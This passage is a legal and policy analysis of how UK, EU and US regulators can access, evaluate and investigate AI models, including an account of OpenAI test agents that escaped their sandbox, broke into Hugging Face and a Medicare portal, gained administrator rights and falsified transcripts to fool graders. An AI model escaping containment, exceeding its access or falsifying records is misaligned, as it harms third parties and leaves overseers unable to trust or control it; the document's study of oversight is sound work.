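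Technology notices show how long an official standard can take to set. Before Ofcom can require a service to use a particular tool for detecting child abuse or terrorism material, ministers must approve minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit the tool against them. Ofcom's consultation received over 800 responses, 782 of them from a campaign in support of encryption. At the end of 2025, more than two years after the Act passed, Ofcom was still preparing its advice to ministers. A standard for weapons safeguards would probably be harder to write, because attackers keep changing their methods and much of the evidence is secret.

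| What the expert needs | Section 104 report | DSA Article 37 audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model with and without its safeguards | Probably, as reasonable assistance, but untested | Unclear; the right is to relevant data and premises |
| Help from staff and suppliers | Yes, including former staff and contractors | The company must answer questions; suppliers have no such duty |
| Security clearance | No | No |
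| Computing power | Probably, as assistance or as an expense the company pays | Depends on the contract, at the company's expense |
| A standard of adequacy | No fixed failure rate; Ofcom sets the questions | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" |

Section 104 handles access and payment better than might be expected of a law about social networks, but its limits on subject matter are more serious. If the chatbot were part of a regulated service, Ofcom could plausibly ask an expert whether the service prevents users from encountering instructions that are useful to terrorists. It couldn't ask the same about a model that only the developer's staff can use. A DSA auditor would likewise be limited to the duties of a designated platform or search engine.

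The AI Act comes closer to this assignment because Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself.

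## Inspection, live observation and access to the model

Evaluating a model means running it repeatedly under different conditions. Online safety regulators can watch a company's algorithm run live and, with a magistrate's permission, search an office, but under almost all such powers the company's own staff operate the system.

### Watching through a screen

Section 100(3) of the UK Act gives Ofcom its remote viewing power. Ofcom can use it on a provider of a regulated service, or on a company that supports the service or gives access to it, even if that company has no premises in the UK. An AI laboratory that only holds useful information could receive a written demand but not a remote viewing notice. A laboratory whose model runs inside a social network might count as a supporting company.

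The most useful part of the power is control over the test data. According to its 2025 guidance, Ofcom may supply the dataset itself and protect it with a password, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test. For example, Ofcom could write 5,000 messages of the kind adults use to groom children and watch a platform's detection software sort them. If the software missed 400, Ofcom would have measured an 8 percent failure rate itself instead of relying on the company's test. It could order a repeat a few months later to see whether a fix had worked.

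Ofcom has accepted some limits that make such a test easier to game. It expects to discuss a draft of the notice with the company first, and to use a separate test server where one exists, testing on the live service only in exceptional cases. Using a test server avoids disrupting users, but a company could set it to filter more strictly than the live one. Ofcom could detect this by also asking to watch the live system at work.

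A chatbot on a regulated service would be hard to test fully by remote viewing. Ofcom could hand over 5,000 dangerous questions and count the harmful answers, but real attackers read each refusal, reword the question and try again, sometimes with software that does this thousands of times. Ofcom acknowledges that it can't directly control a service or alter any part of it, and doesn't expect to require open-ended tests. An official could dictate new questions to an employee over a video call, but this would be slow and the company would see every question. Remote viewing can therefore give good evidence of how often a system fails on a known kind of input, but much poorer evidence of how badly it could fail when somebody tries hard.

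### Entering the premises

Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, as enacted, gives Ofcom three further powers, all confined to premises in the UK.

| Power | Notice | When Ofcom can use it | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection without a warrant | 7 days | For any of its functions under the Act, at premises it believes the provider uses for the service | Watch the service and any test Ofcom has ordered; inspect documents and equipment; question anyone present |
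| Audit | 28 days | To check compliance, or to assess the risk of a breach | View documents, algorithms and tests with the company's help; interview staff who agree to it |
| Entry with a warrant | None required | When a magistrate accepts that there are grounds to suspect a breach and that evidence is on the premises, and entry is urgent, for instance, or the company has already refused it | Search; seize documents and equipment; use reasonable force; make people on the premises help |

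"Audit" has a narrower meaning in Schedule 12 than in ordinary use, because Ofcom or people it authorises carry it out. The "independent audit" that Ofcom (2026) was considering for children's feeds is not a Schedule 12 audit. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* repeats the phrase, and Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) reads it, surely correctly, as a reference to skilled person's reports.

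Officials can learn more on the premises than on a video call. They can ask an engineer what a document means, or notice a system nobody had mentioned. But they can't run their own experiments, because during an inspection or audit they can only watch a test the company performs. With a warrant they may operate equipment themselves, but only to get stored information into a form they can read and take away.

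Of all Ofcom's powers, a warrant comes closest to letting it take a model, because officials can seize equipment and keep it for as long as necessary. They would probably obtain very little, because a warrant covers only UK premises that the provider uses for its regulated service, and developers normally keep a frontier model's weights in data centres, which may be abroad or belong to a cloud company. Officials can also demand electronic information that staff can reach from those premises, but the information must be in a "visible and legible" form, which suits emails and spreadsheets much better than a trillion weights. Even with a complete copy of the model, Ofcom would need a large bank of specialised chips to run it.

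Anyone who intentionally obstructs an inspection or search, ignores an official's requirement without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly gives false information can be imprisoned for up to two years. For audits, the schedule makes only intentional obstruction an offence. But a company that ignores an audit notice gives Ofcom one of the grounds it needs for a warrant.

Ofcom doesn't expect to enter premises often, and will probably do so only when its other powers are unlikely to obtain the information it needs. According to Linklaters, Ofcom had indicated until May 2026 that it would also reserve remote viewing and skilled person's reports for the most serious cases. In August, Ofcom listed audits and interviews among its tools but gave no example of either.

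### Databases and algorithms under the Digital Services Act

On paper, the European Commission can go further with very large platforms. Article 40 of the DSA requires a platform to explain, on request, the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts, and require the platform to preserve documents. Under Article 69, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, and require explanations of the company's IT systems and algorithms. A platform that refuses an inspection or disobeys an order under Article 72 can be fined up to 1 percent of its turnover.

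Article 72 doesn't define access to an algorithm. It could mean reading the code, watching the system run, or sending it inputs. The code of a modern recommender system reveals little by itself, because the ranking depends on learned weights and on data about each user. A language model's code reveals even less, since it is short compared with the weights. The Commission could argue that access to an algorithm must include the weights, because the system can't run without them. A platform could reply that the legislature would have named the weights if it had meant to include something so valuable.

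The Commission has used powers of this kind on X, whose recommender system it had been formally investigating since December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it asked X to provide, by 15 February, internal documents about the system and any recent changes to it. It ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, so that officials could examine directly how X moderates content and how accounts go viral.

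The preservation order may have been the most valuable of these demands, because without it a later investigator might have found only the newest version of the ranking system. The API access was probably more limited than it sounds. Officials could use such an API to measure which accounts spread fastest, but they couldn't give the ranking software an invented user's history and see which posts it chose.

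In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. But it had still not ruled on the recommender system in January 2026, when it widened that part of the case to cover X's switch to a system based on Grok. X was thus replacing the system a year after the Commission's demands about it, and an AI developer could replace a model faster than that.

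### The access talks of May 2026

In May 2026, three months before its powers over AI models began, the Commission wanted to examine two models with strong hacking abilities and had to rely on the developers' goodwill. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had started the debate over AI and cyberattacks. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the exchanges good but said they had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested it.

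The Commission had an offer of access to one model but couldn't describe any prospect of access to the other, and the difference depended on the companies. It isn't clear that Anthropic refused anything. But a regulator is in a weak position if it can't say publicly whether it has asked for access. The Commission also could hardly have warned Anthropic of consequences, since there were none.

The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly, although it has no statutory power to demand a model either. Anthropic was probably more willing to give it access because the institute employs specialists and had tested earlier models for the same companies.

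The Commission, by contrast, hadn't decided who would use the access OpenAI was offering. Regnier named three possible recipients: the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office, and DG Connect, the Commission department that the AI Office belongs to. When Politico asked how the Commission would prevent the access from becoming a security risk itself, he promised the necessary precautions but didn't specify them. A developer could reasonably hesitate to open a model that can break into networks without knowing who would use it or how the access would be secured. The same concern would remain if the law required the developer to give access.

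### Article 92 step by step

The European Commission's AI Office can now evaluate a model even if the provider hasn't offered access. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows an evaluation on either of two grounds. The Office may check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models in the systemic-risk category.

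The compliance ground makes document requests a preliminary step. A provider could insist that the AI Office request documents, read them and identify what is missing before it evaluates the model, and could delay the evaluation by answering slowly. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, so the Office could evaluate the model without requesting documents first. It would typically do so after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, but it doesn't have to wait for one. The systemic-risk ground is the better choice for a model that might help with large cyberattacks.

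On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. Consultation will take some time and may let people from 27 governments know about a sensitive evaluation before it begins.

The Office can then choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This resembles the talks of May 2026, except that the provider now knows the Office can follow up with a binding demand. The dialogue could also help the Office learn which tools the provider's researchers use, so that it asks for the right ones.

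The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. The maximum fine is the same as for ignoring a document request.

Article 92 describes the access as "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which it adopted on 20 July 2026 and which took effect on 10 August, the Commission rejected the reading that this excludes weights. A developer could otherwise have argued for that reading, since the legislature mentioned source code but not weights.

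### What an access decision can demand

In the regulation, the European Commission lists what it may ask a provider to open up:

- the model through an API, or "internal access";
- the source code;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system state, which evaluators may inspect and modify while they interact with the model.

Access may also include every level that the provider gives its own employees. This is probably the most powerful item, because developers' researchers can use helpful-only versions, turn classifiers off and fine-tune models. Evaluators with the same access don't need to argue for each of these separately. If a developer builds a better tool for studying its models, the Commission can ask for that too. A developer could respond by restricting its own staff, but that would make their work harder.

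The employee clause also helps where the rest of the list is vague. For example, modifying the system state plausibly covers changing activations during a conversation, but it less clearly covers fine-tuning, which alters the weights and lasts beyond the conversation. If the company's researchers can fine-tune the model, the employee clause should cover fine-tuning anyway.

The access decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and may set minimum speeds. If the provider allowed one attempt a minute, the 30,000 attacks in the weapons example would take three weeks, compared with a little over eight hours at one a second. More generally, the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

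Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding weights just to check whether a provider's documentation was up to date. A provider could also argue that the Commission has given itself more power than the legislature gave it, since an implementing regulation can only fill in the detail of the law above it. The Commission could reasonably reply that "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended and that many evaluations need access to the model's internals, but the Court of Justice would have to decide.

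The Commission can make the provider disable logging of the evaluators' activity "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The provider could otherwise use a log of their questions to train its next version to pass the same test, or recognise the evaluators' traffic and return more cautious answers. But security teams also use logs to detect intruders. If someone stole an evaluator's password during an unlogged evaluation, the provider might never notice the break-in. It would be safer for the evaluators to keep the log themselves while the provider records only how much data leaves its servers, which the "to the extent necessary" wording would allow.

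The Commission can also arrange to receive information in real time, and it sets the method and duration itself. It could use this power to observe a model over several weeks, whereas Ofcom doesn't expect to observe a social media algorithm for that long. Written evidence may be harder to submit, because the Commission treats a digital document as not received if it contains malware, and a complete transcript of a model writing a working exploit arguably does. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, so the likely result is a delay.

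The Commission can find experts through a public call, a standing list, its scientific panel or a separate procedure under the EU's financial rules. To judge their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, which seems wise because groups such as METR and Apollo Research got much of their experience by testing models under agreements with developers. The Commission must assess an expert's information security before appointing them, and it can end the appointment if the expert stops protecting confidential material properly.

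A provider can object to an expert, but the objection is a ground for dismissing the expert only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that they fail the legal criteria. A provider therefore can't easily stall an evaluation by objecting to every expert.

If evidence from an evaluation suggests a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Ofcom's inspectors and the Commission's DSA officials may get to see a harmful algorithm, but neither has a power designed to keep a dangerous model from being released.

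### Where the weights should stay

Developers can fairly object that a regulator holding a copy of the weights becomes another target for thieves. In December 2020, for example, the European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in which hackers accessed documents that BioNTech and Pfizer had submitted for approval of their covid vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online. Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief would have a working system and could train it to stop refusing requests.

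Each extra copy adds to the risk. As an illustration, imagine that every organisation holding the weights has a 2 percent chance of losing them in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>n</sup>

If each holder of a model has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 2 percent when only the developer has the model, about 4 percent if one regulator also has a copy, and about 11 percent if five regulators in different countries do. The 2 percent is invented, and a regulator might be better or worse protected than the developer. But a regulator that held several companies' models would be a more attractive target than any single company, so its risk would probably be higher.

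The objection is strong against the Commission holding a copy of the weights, but much weaker against access to them. An access decision can let evaluators work with the weights without giving the Commission a copy. Article 78 of the AI Act also favours access over possession, because it requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. If evaluators could run the same test on the developer's servers, the Commission would find it hard to argue that a copy was strictly necessary.

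The most cautious arrangement is to examine the model on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. Evaluators work in a secure room, on machines with no internet connection, and take away only results that the developer has checked for secrets. But the developer controls the building and the hardware, so it could watch the evaluators or load a different version from the one it sells.

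Evaluators could check that the model they inspect on site is the one customers use by comparing the hashes of the two weights files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters a single number in the weights. The check only works if evaluators can compute both hashes themselves, which is one reason why access to the hosting infrastructure matters. European experts would probably have to spend weeks in California, though travel for a small team would be a minor part of an evaluation's cost.

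With secure remote access, evaluators send their own analysis software to the developer's servers and receive the results. A limit on outgoing data protects the weights by slowing any theft. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte. If the connection let out one gigabyte a day, a thief who took over the connection would need almost three years to copy the weights.

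The same limit would hamper some of the evaluators' work. For example, a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers would generate about two megabytes of activations for every word or piece of a word it reads, so a 1,000-word conversation would use up at least two days' allowance. The evaluators would therefore have to analyse the activations on the developer's side and export only the results. That would work for something like a lie detector, which turns the activations into one score per reply, but it would be a real handicap for exploratory research, when nobody knows in advance which numbers will matter.

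A data limit also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model. Someone who got into an evaluator's account could ask a helpful-only version for exploits without taking the weights. Remote access therefore needs strict identity checks, a short list of approved users and a way to cut the connection at once.

Custody of the model would give a regulator the most independence. The regulator could test without the developer watching, repeat the tests when somebody discovered a new attack, and keep a version that the developer might otherwise delete. But it would need its own chips and a permanent security team, which would be difficult for an office as thinly staffed as the AI Office. It would probably still depend on the developer's engineers to get the model running as well as it does in the company's own products. If the model ran badly, the tests would understate what it can do.

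None of this matters much for a model whose weights the developer has published, since a thief could download them. For closed models, remote access seems the best default once a secure enough connection exists. Evaluators would visit the developer when they need raw internals or have to check the hardware. Custody makes most sense for preserving evidence, for instance when the Commission suspects that a developer gave its evaluators a doctored model. The Commission could then hold an encrypted copy while the developer kept half of the key, so that a thief who broke into the Commission alone could not open the file.

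## Incident records and investigations

When an AI model does something harmful or unauthorised, most of the evidence is on its developer's computers. An overseer needs three legal tools to get it: a duty on the company to report what happened, a duty to preserve the records, and a power for officials to collect those records, question staff and test the model. The other two depend on the duty to report, because officials can't order a company to keep the logs of an incident they don't know about.

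### What online safety law provides

The reporting duties in online safety laws concern what users do. Section 66 of the UK Act provides for platforms to report to the National Crime Agency the child sexual abuse material they find. Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Neither would make a company report that its own software had broken into someone else's computers. Ofcom could use an information notice to ask about a failure of a regulated service, but an official would first have to suspect the failure.

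The UK's data preservation notices are strict but very narrow. Ofcom must send them when a coroner gives it certain information about a child's death. They support Ofcom's power under section 101 to demand information for the coroner, or for a procurator fiscal in Scotland. Before the duty began on 30 September 2025, a platform might have routinely deleted the child's data before the coroner's questions arrived. Ofcom may also send a notice to certain other companies.

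This design is sensible because Ofcom acts on an event outside the company, so it doesn't rely on the company's honesty, and because the data is preserved before anyone has decided what to ask. An AI equivalent would also need an outside signal, such as a complaint from the victim of a break-in, and would fail whenever the victim hadn't noticed the break-in.

The European Commission's retention orders cover far more subjects. Its January 2025 order to X, for example, covered documents about future changes to X's recommender system. A similar order could require an AI developer to keep the logs of every future test of a named model, but the Commission's power applies only to very large platforms and search engines. An order to keep documents about a system also doesn't require the company to keep the old version usable.

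Ofcom's powers are strongest once it has opened an investigation. The provider must then cooperate fully, and under section 106 Ofcom can require the provider's officers and employees to attend an interview and explain what happened. The Commission's DSA officials can interview only people who consent, though they can demand explanations during an inspection.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

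In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment, worked together against their instructions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The public learned of this from the companies, when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI had taken at least a week to realise this, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

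OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

| Subject | What OpenAI and the investigators agreed, or OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Time | Two days at first; six in the end, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
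| Questions | Seven, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the part played by the test itself |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Computing | Free API credits, of which the investigators used roughly $400,000; no fee |
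| The main model | No access |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |

The investigators' remit excluded assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. They also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

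The investigators describe OpenAI's cooperation warmly. The company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and by the last visit it had raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. It also let them use a model without the cyber classifiers, which had been blocking their analysis of hacking transcripts. The Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

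This praise deserves some weight, because the investigators saw how OpenAI behaved when they asked for more. But they also had reason to care about OpenAI's reaction. METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgements in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

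Critics objected mainly to the scope. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. He wanted to know what the company knew and when. Other critics thought three people were far too few, and argued that a report is not independent if its subject can redact it.

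The redactions seem to have done limited damage. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text notes. But OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

The limits on scope were a much bigger problem. According to METR's chronology, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on an internal OpenAI system on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed a vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A regulator would ask early on whether the restart was reasonable, but the agreement kept the investigators from answering that question.

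### What the records demand of an investigator

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose the average was only two million, or about 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, which is over 70 years of full-time work. If a regulator used an information notice to obtain the complete record, its staff could not realistically read it all.

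METR's team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The $400,000 of credits is small compared with the £2.5 million average cost of an FCA skilled person's review, but a regulator would need to have the money, or a power to make the company pay, within days. The regulator would also need a model that doesn't refuse to read about hacking.

The choice of model was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol had produced about 5 percent of the agents' activity in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. In another, it missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and nobody noticed for a while. The team checked what it could by hand, but the tools wrote well over a thousand pages. METR found no case in which the model lied, but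 says it might have missed one.

A regulator could reduce this risk by using another company's model, but that would send one developer's secrets to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would avoid this, but it would need expensive chips, and the model might be worse at following a complicated hack. None of the information powers in online safety law or the AI Act specifies which tools officials may use to analyse the material they receive, so a regulator would do well to decide this before the first large incident.

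Even reading every transcript would not have been enough, because OpenAI had selected them. It supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and the investigators learned during the second that it had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds the agents that attacked Hugging Face but can miss those that helped prepare the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message channel and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

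The investigators then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The test works because the messages and the transcripts come from different systems, so each can be used to find gaps in the other. A regulator could repeat it, provided it asked for both records in raw form and for the search the company had used.

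At least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the set, also contained entries that agents had falsified. The team found only small, obvious experiments and no sign of anything more ambitious, but skilful falsification would be hard to see in a transcript. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages. OpenAI copied the messages for its investigation the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered much, but can't rule it out.

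Laws that punish companies for false answers are weak when a developer's own AI agents falsify its logs. The Ofcom offence and the AI Act fine both require some fault by the company, and a developer that honestly hands over falsified logs may not be at fault. It would be better protection for developers to keep a second log where the agents can't reach it, so that investigators could compare the two.

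Evidence can also disappear before anyone knows that it matters. On 6 July, while repairing the vulnerability, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages that earlier agents had left there. The repair was understandable, and no agent had yet attacked Hugging Face, but it left investigators with only one transcript and no message traffic from the days before the change. No regulator could have ordered OpenAI to save the messages, because nobody outside the company knew about them, so only a standing duty to keep such records would have preserved them.

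Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose that investigators collect AI evidence in order of how fast it disappears. They would start with the model's working memory and the exact text it was processing, which companies rarely store. Logs come next, then the databases the system consulted, and finally the weights and training records. A regulator typically starts with black-box access, and if the developer updates the model without telling anyone, the same question can get a different answer. A preservation notice that arrives three weeks after an incident will therefore mostly save the evidence that lasts longest.

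Investigators need to talk to staff too. The nine OpenAI researchers explained how they had put the datasets together, which the files alone didn't show. One of them mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took instructions from each other. Investigators could have obtained either fact through a written request, but only if they already knew to ask. Ofcom's power to require interviews fits this need well. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which cover information requests and evaluations, don't mention interviews.

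The biggest gap in the investigation was the lack of access to the main model, an unreleased research version responsible for about 95 percent of the agents' activity. OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to research, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a reasonable way to secure a dangerous model, and it preserves the evidence. But nobody could rerun the test with, say, clearer instructions or solvable tasks to see whether the model would still misbehave. The investigators could report what the agents wrote about their reasons but couldn't test it.

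METR had earlier set out what a full investigation would require, according to The Decoder. Investigators would run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or the test environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also have the developer train versions of the model without some of that data, to find which part caused the problem. METR expects such work to take weeks or months. Article 92 of the AI Act would cover running the model, if the Act applies to unreleased models. Retraining would be harder to compel, since it requires the developer to build something new.

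### Which incidents a developer must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, lists four kinds:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
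- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California, the theft of a model's weights therefore creates no duty to report if nobody is hurt, however dangerous the model is.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm done. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines for these reports and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, among the incidents to report.

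| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
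| AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |

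Of these, only the code makes the Hugging Face break-in seem clearly reportable. The main model may fall outside the EU rules because it was unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was on the market. A five-day reporting deadline counted from OpenAI's announcement would have fallen on 26 July, a week before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

California's position is less clear than many accounts suggest. Goyal and colleagues write that the incident did not trigger SB 53's duty, which they describe as limited to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour "outside of an evaluation". They cite Mission Local, which reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

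Goyal and colleagues are right about the state's position, but they describe the law too broadly. The statute excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The break-in is therefore not excluded merely because it happened during an evaluation.

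Nobody was injured and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold, so only the fourth kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the break-in possibly met some of the conditions, but found it much less clear that it met all of them. On deception, they noted that outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.

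METR's report, published a month later, found that at least a fifth of the agents in its data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and some succeeded in a small way. They were trying to fool the automated program they believed would grade them, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A developer uses a grading program to learn what its model has done, so fooling one could plausibly count as deceiving the developer, though OpenAI could reply that the legislature had something more sinister in mind.

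Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet, because the actual harm fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days, which is at least some evidence of both. The incident was therefore arguably reportable, though it would take a court to settle the point. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published the best evidence on deception.

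The dispute shows a flaw in the definition. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need a full investigation to know whether its model deceived it, although reports are meant to prompt such investigations. They would base the duty to report on simpler facts that a developer could check in an afternoon, such as whether an event was unexpected or revealed a security failure.

A report under SB 53 would have given California very little information anyway. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report, but the provisions on incident reports give it no power to demand the logs. The EU code calls for much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with updates until the developer has resolved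 the incident.

Officials have had to seek details of the hack elsewhere. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but had little success, according to Mission Local. About a month after the incident, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, none of which triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

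### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Australian government learned only in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Goyal and colleagues mention the breaches of Hugging Face and Australian government websites as a reason for the recent calls for independent oversight.

A government in this position would first want to know when OpenAI discovered the access. If the company discovered it in June and waited to disclose it, that was a serious disclosure failure, but if it discovered it in September while searching old logs, its monitoring had failed. Only OpenAI's internal records can show which happened, and Australia has no power designed to obtain them.

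The eSafety Commissioner's notices are poorly suited to incidents in which an AI agent gets into a government computer. She could ask how ChatGPT protects its users, but such an agent is not harming a user of the service. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data. It would therefore apply to the government agency, not to the company whose agent got in.

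The police have a stronger claim to the records because unauthorised access to a computer is a crime. But they would have to get the evidence from an American company. They would also have to prove what a person knew or intended, and the AI agents may have acted without anyone's knowledge. A criminal inquiry might therefore find that nobody committed a crime and leave the government's main questions unanswered.

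SB 53 would have helped only if the access met the same disputed test of deception and catastrophic risk. If the portal had been European and the breach serious enough, the code of practice might have required OpenAI to report it to the AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell a computer's owner that the developer's agents have accessed it.

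The delay also affects what evidence survives. An agency that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have had no logs left from June by the time it heard, and would have had to rely entirely on OpenAI's account. Other owners may not have heard at all. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

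## Who can be compelled: services, unreleased models and foreign companies

Ofcom can send an information notice to almost anyone, but its stronger powers and the section 109 offences apply only where there is a regulated service. Most of the Act therefore does not apply to a company outside the definition of a regulated service.

### Grok on X and Grok on its own

For several weeks around the start of 2026, the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children for users of X. In January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, which has Grok built in (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*). X is a user-to-user service, so it has duties about illegal content whether a person or a chatbot made it. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, a chatbot that runs independently of a social network may fall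 entirely outside Ofcom's enforcement powers.

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) sets out the test, which Ofcom has confirmed. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other;
- it doesn't search several websites or databases to answer;
- it doesn't generate pornographic content.

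How the Act treats a request for an illegal image depends on where the user makes it, even when the model is the same. The Act covers a request made on X because other users can see the result. A separate app that also searches the web may count as a search service. If the app answers only from the model, its provider has no duty to prevent illegal images. A pornographic image would bring the app under the Act's rules on age checks, but these only keep children from seeing the image, so they do little to prevent the crime when making the image is itself illegal.

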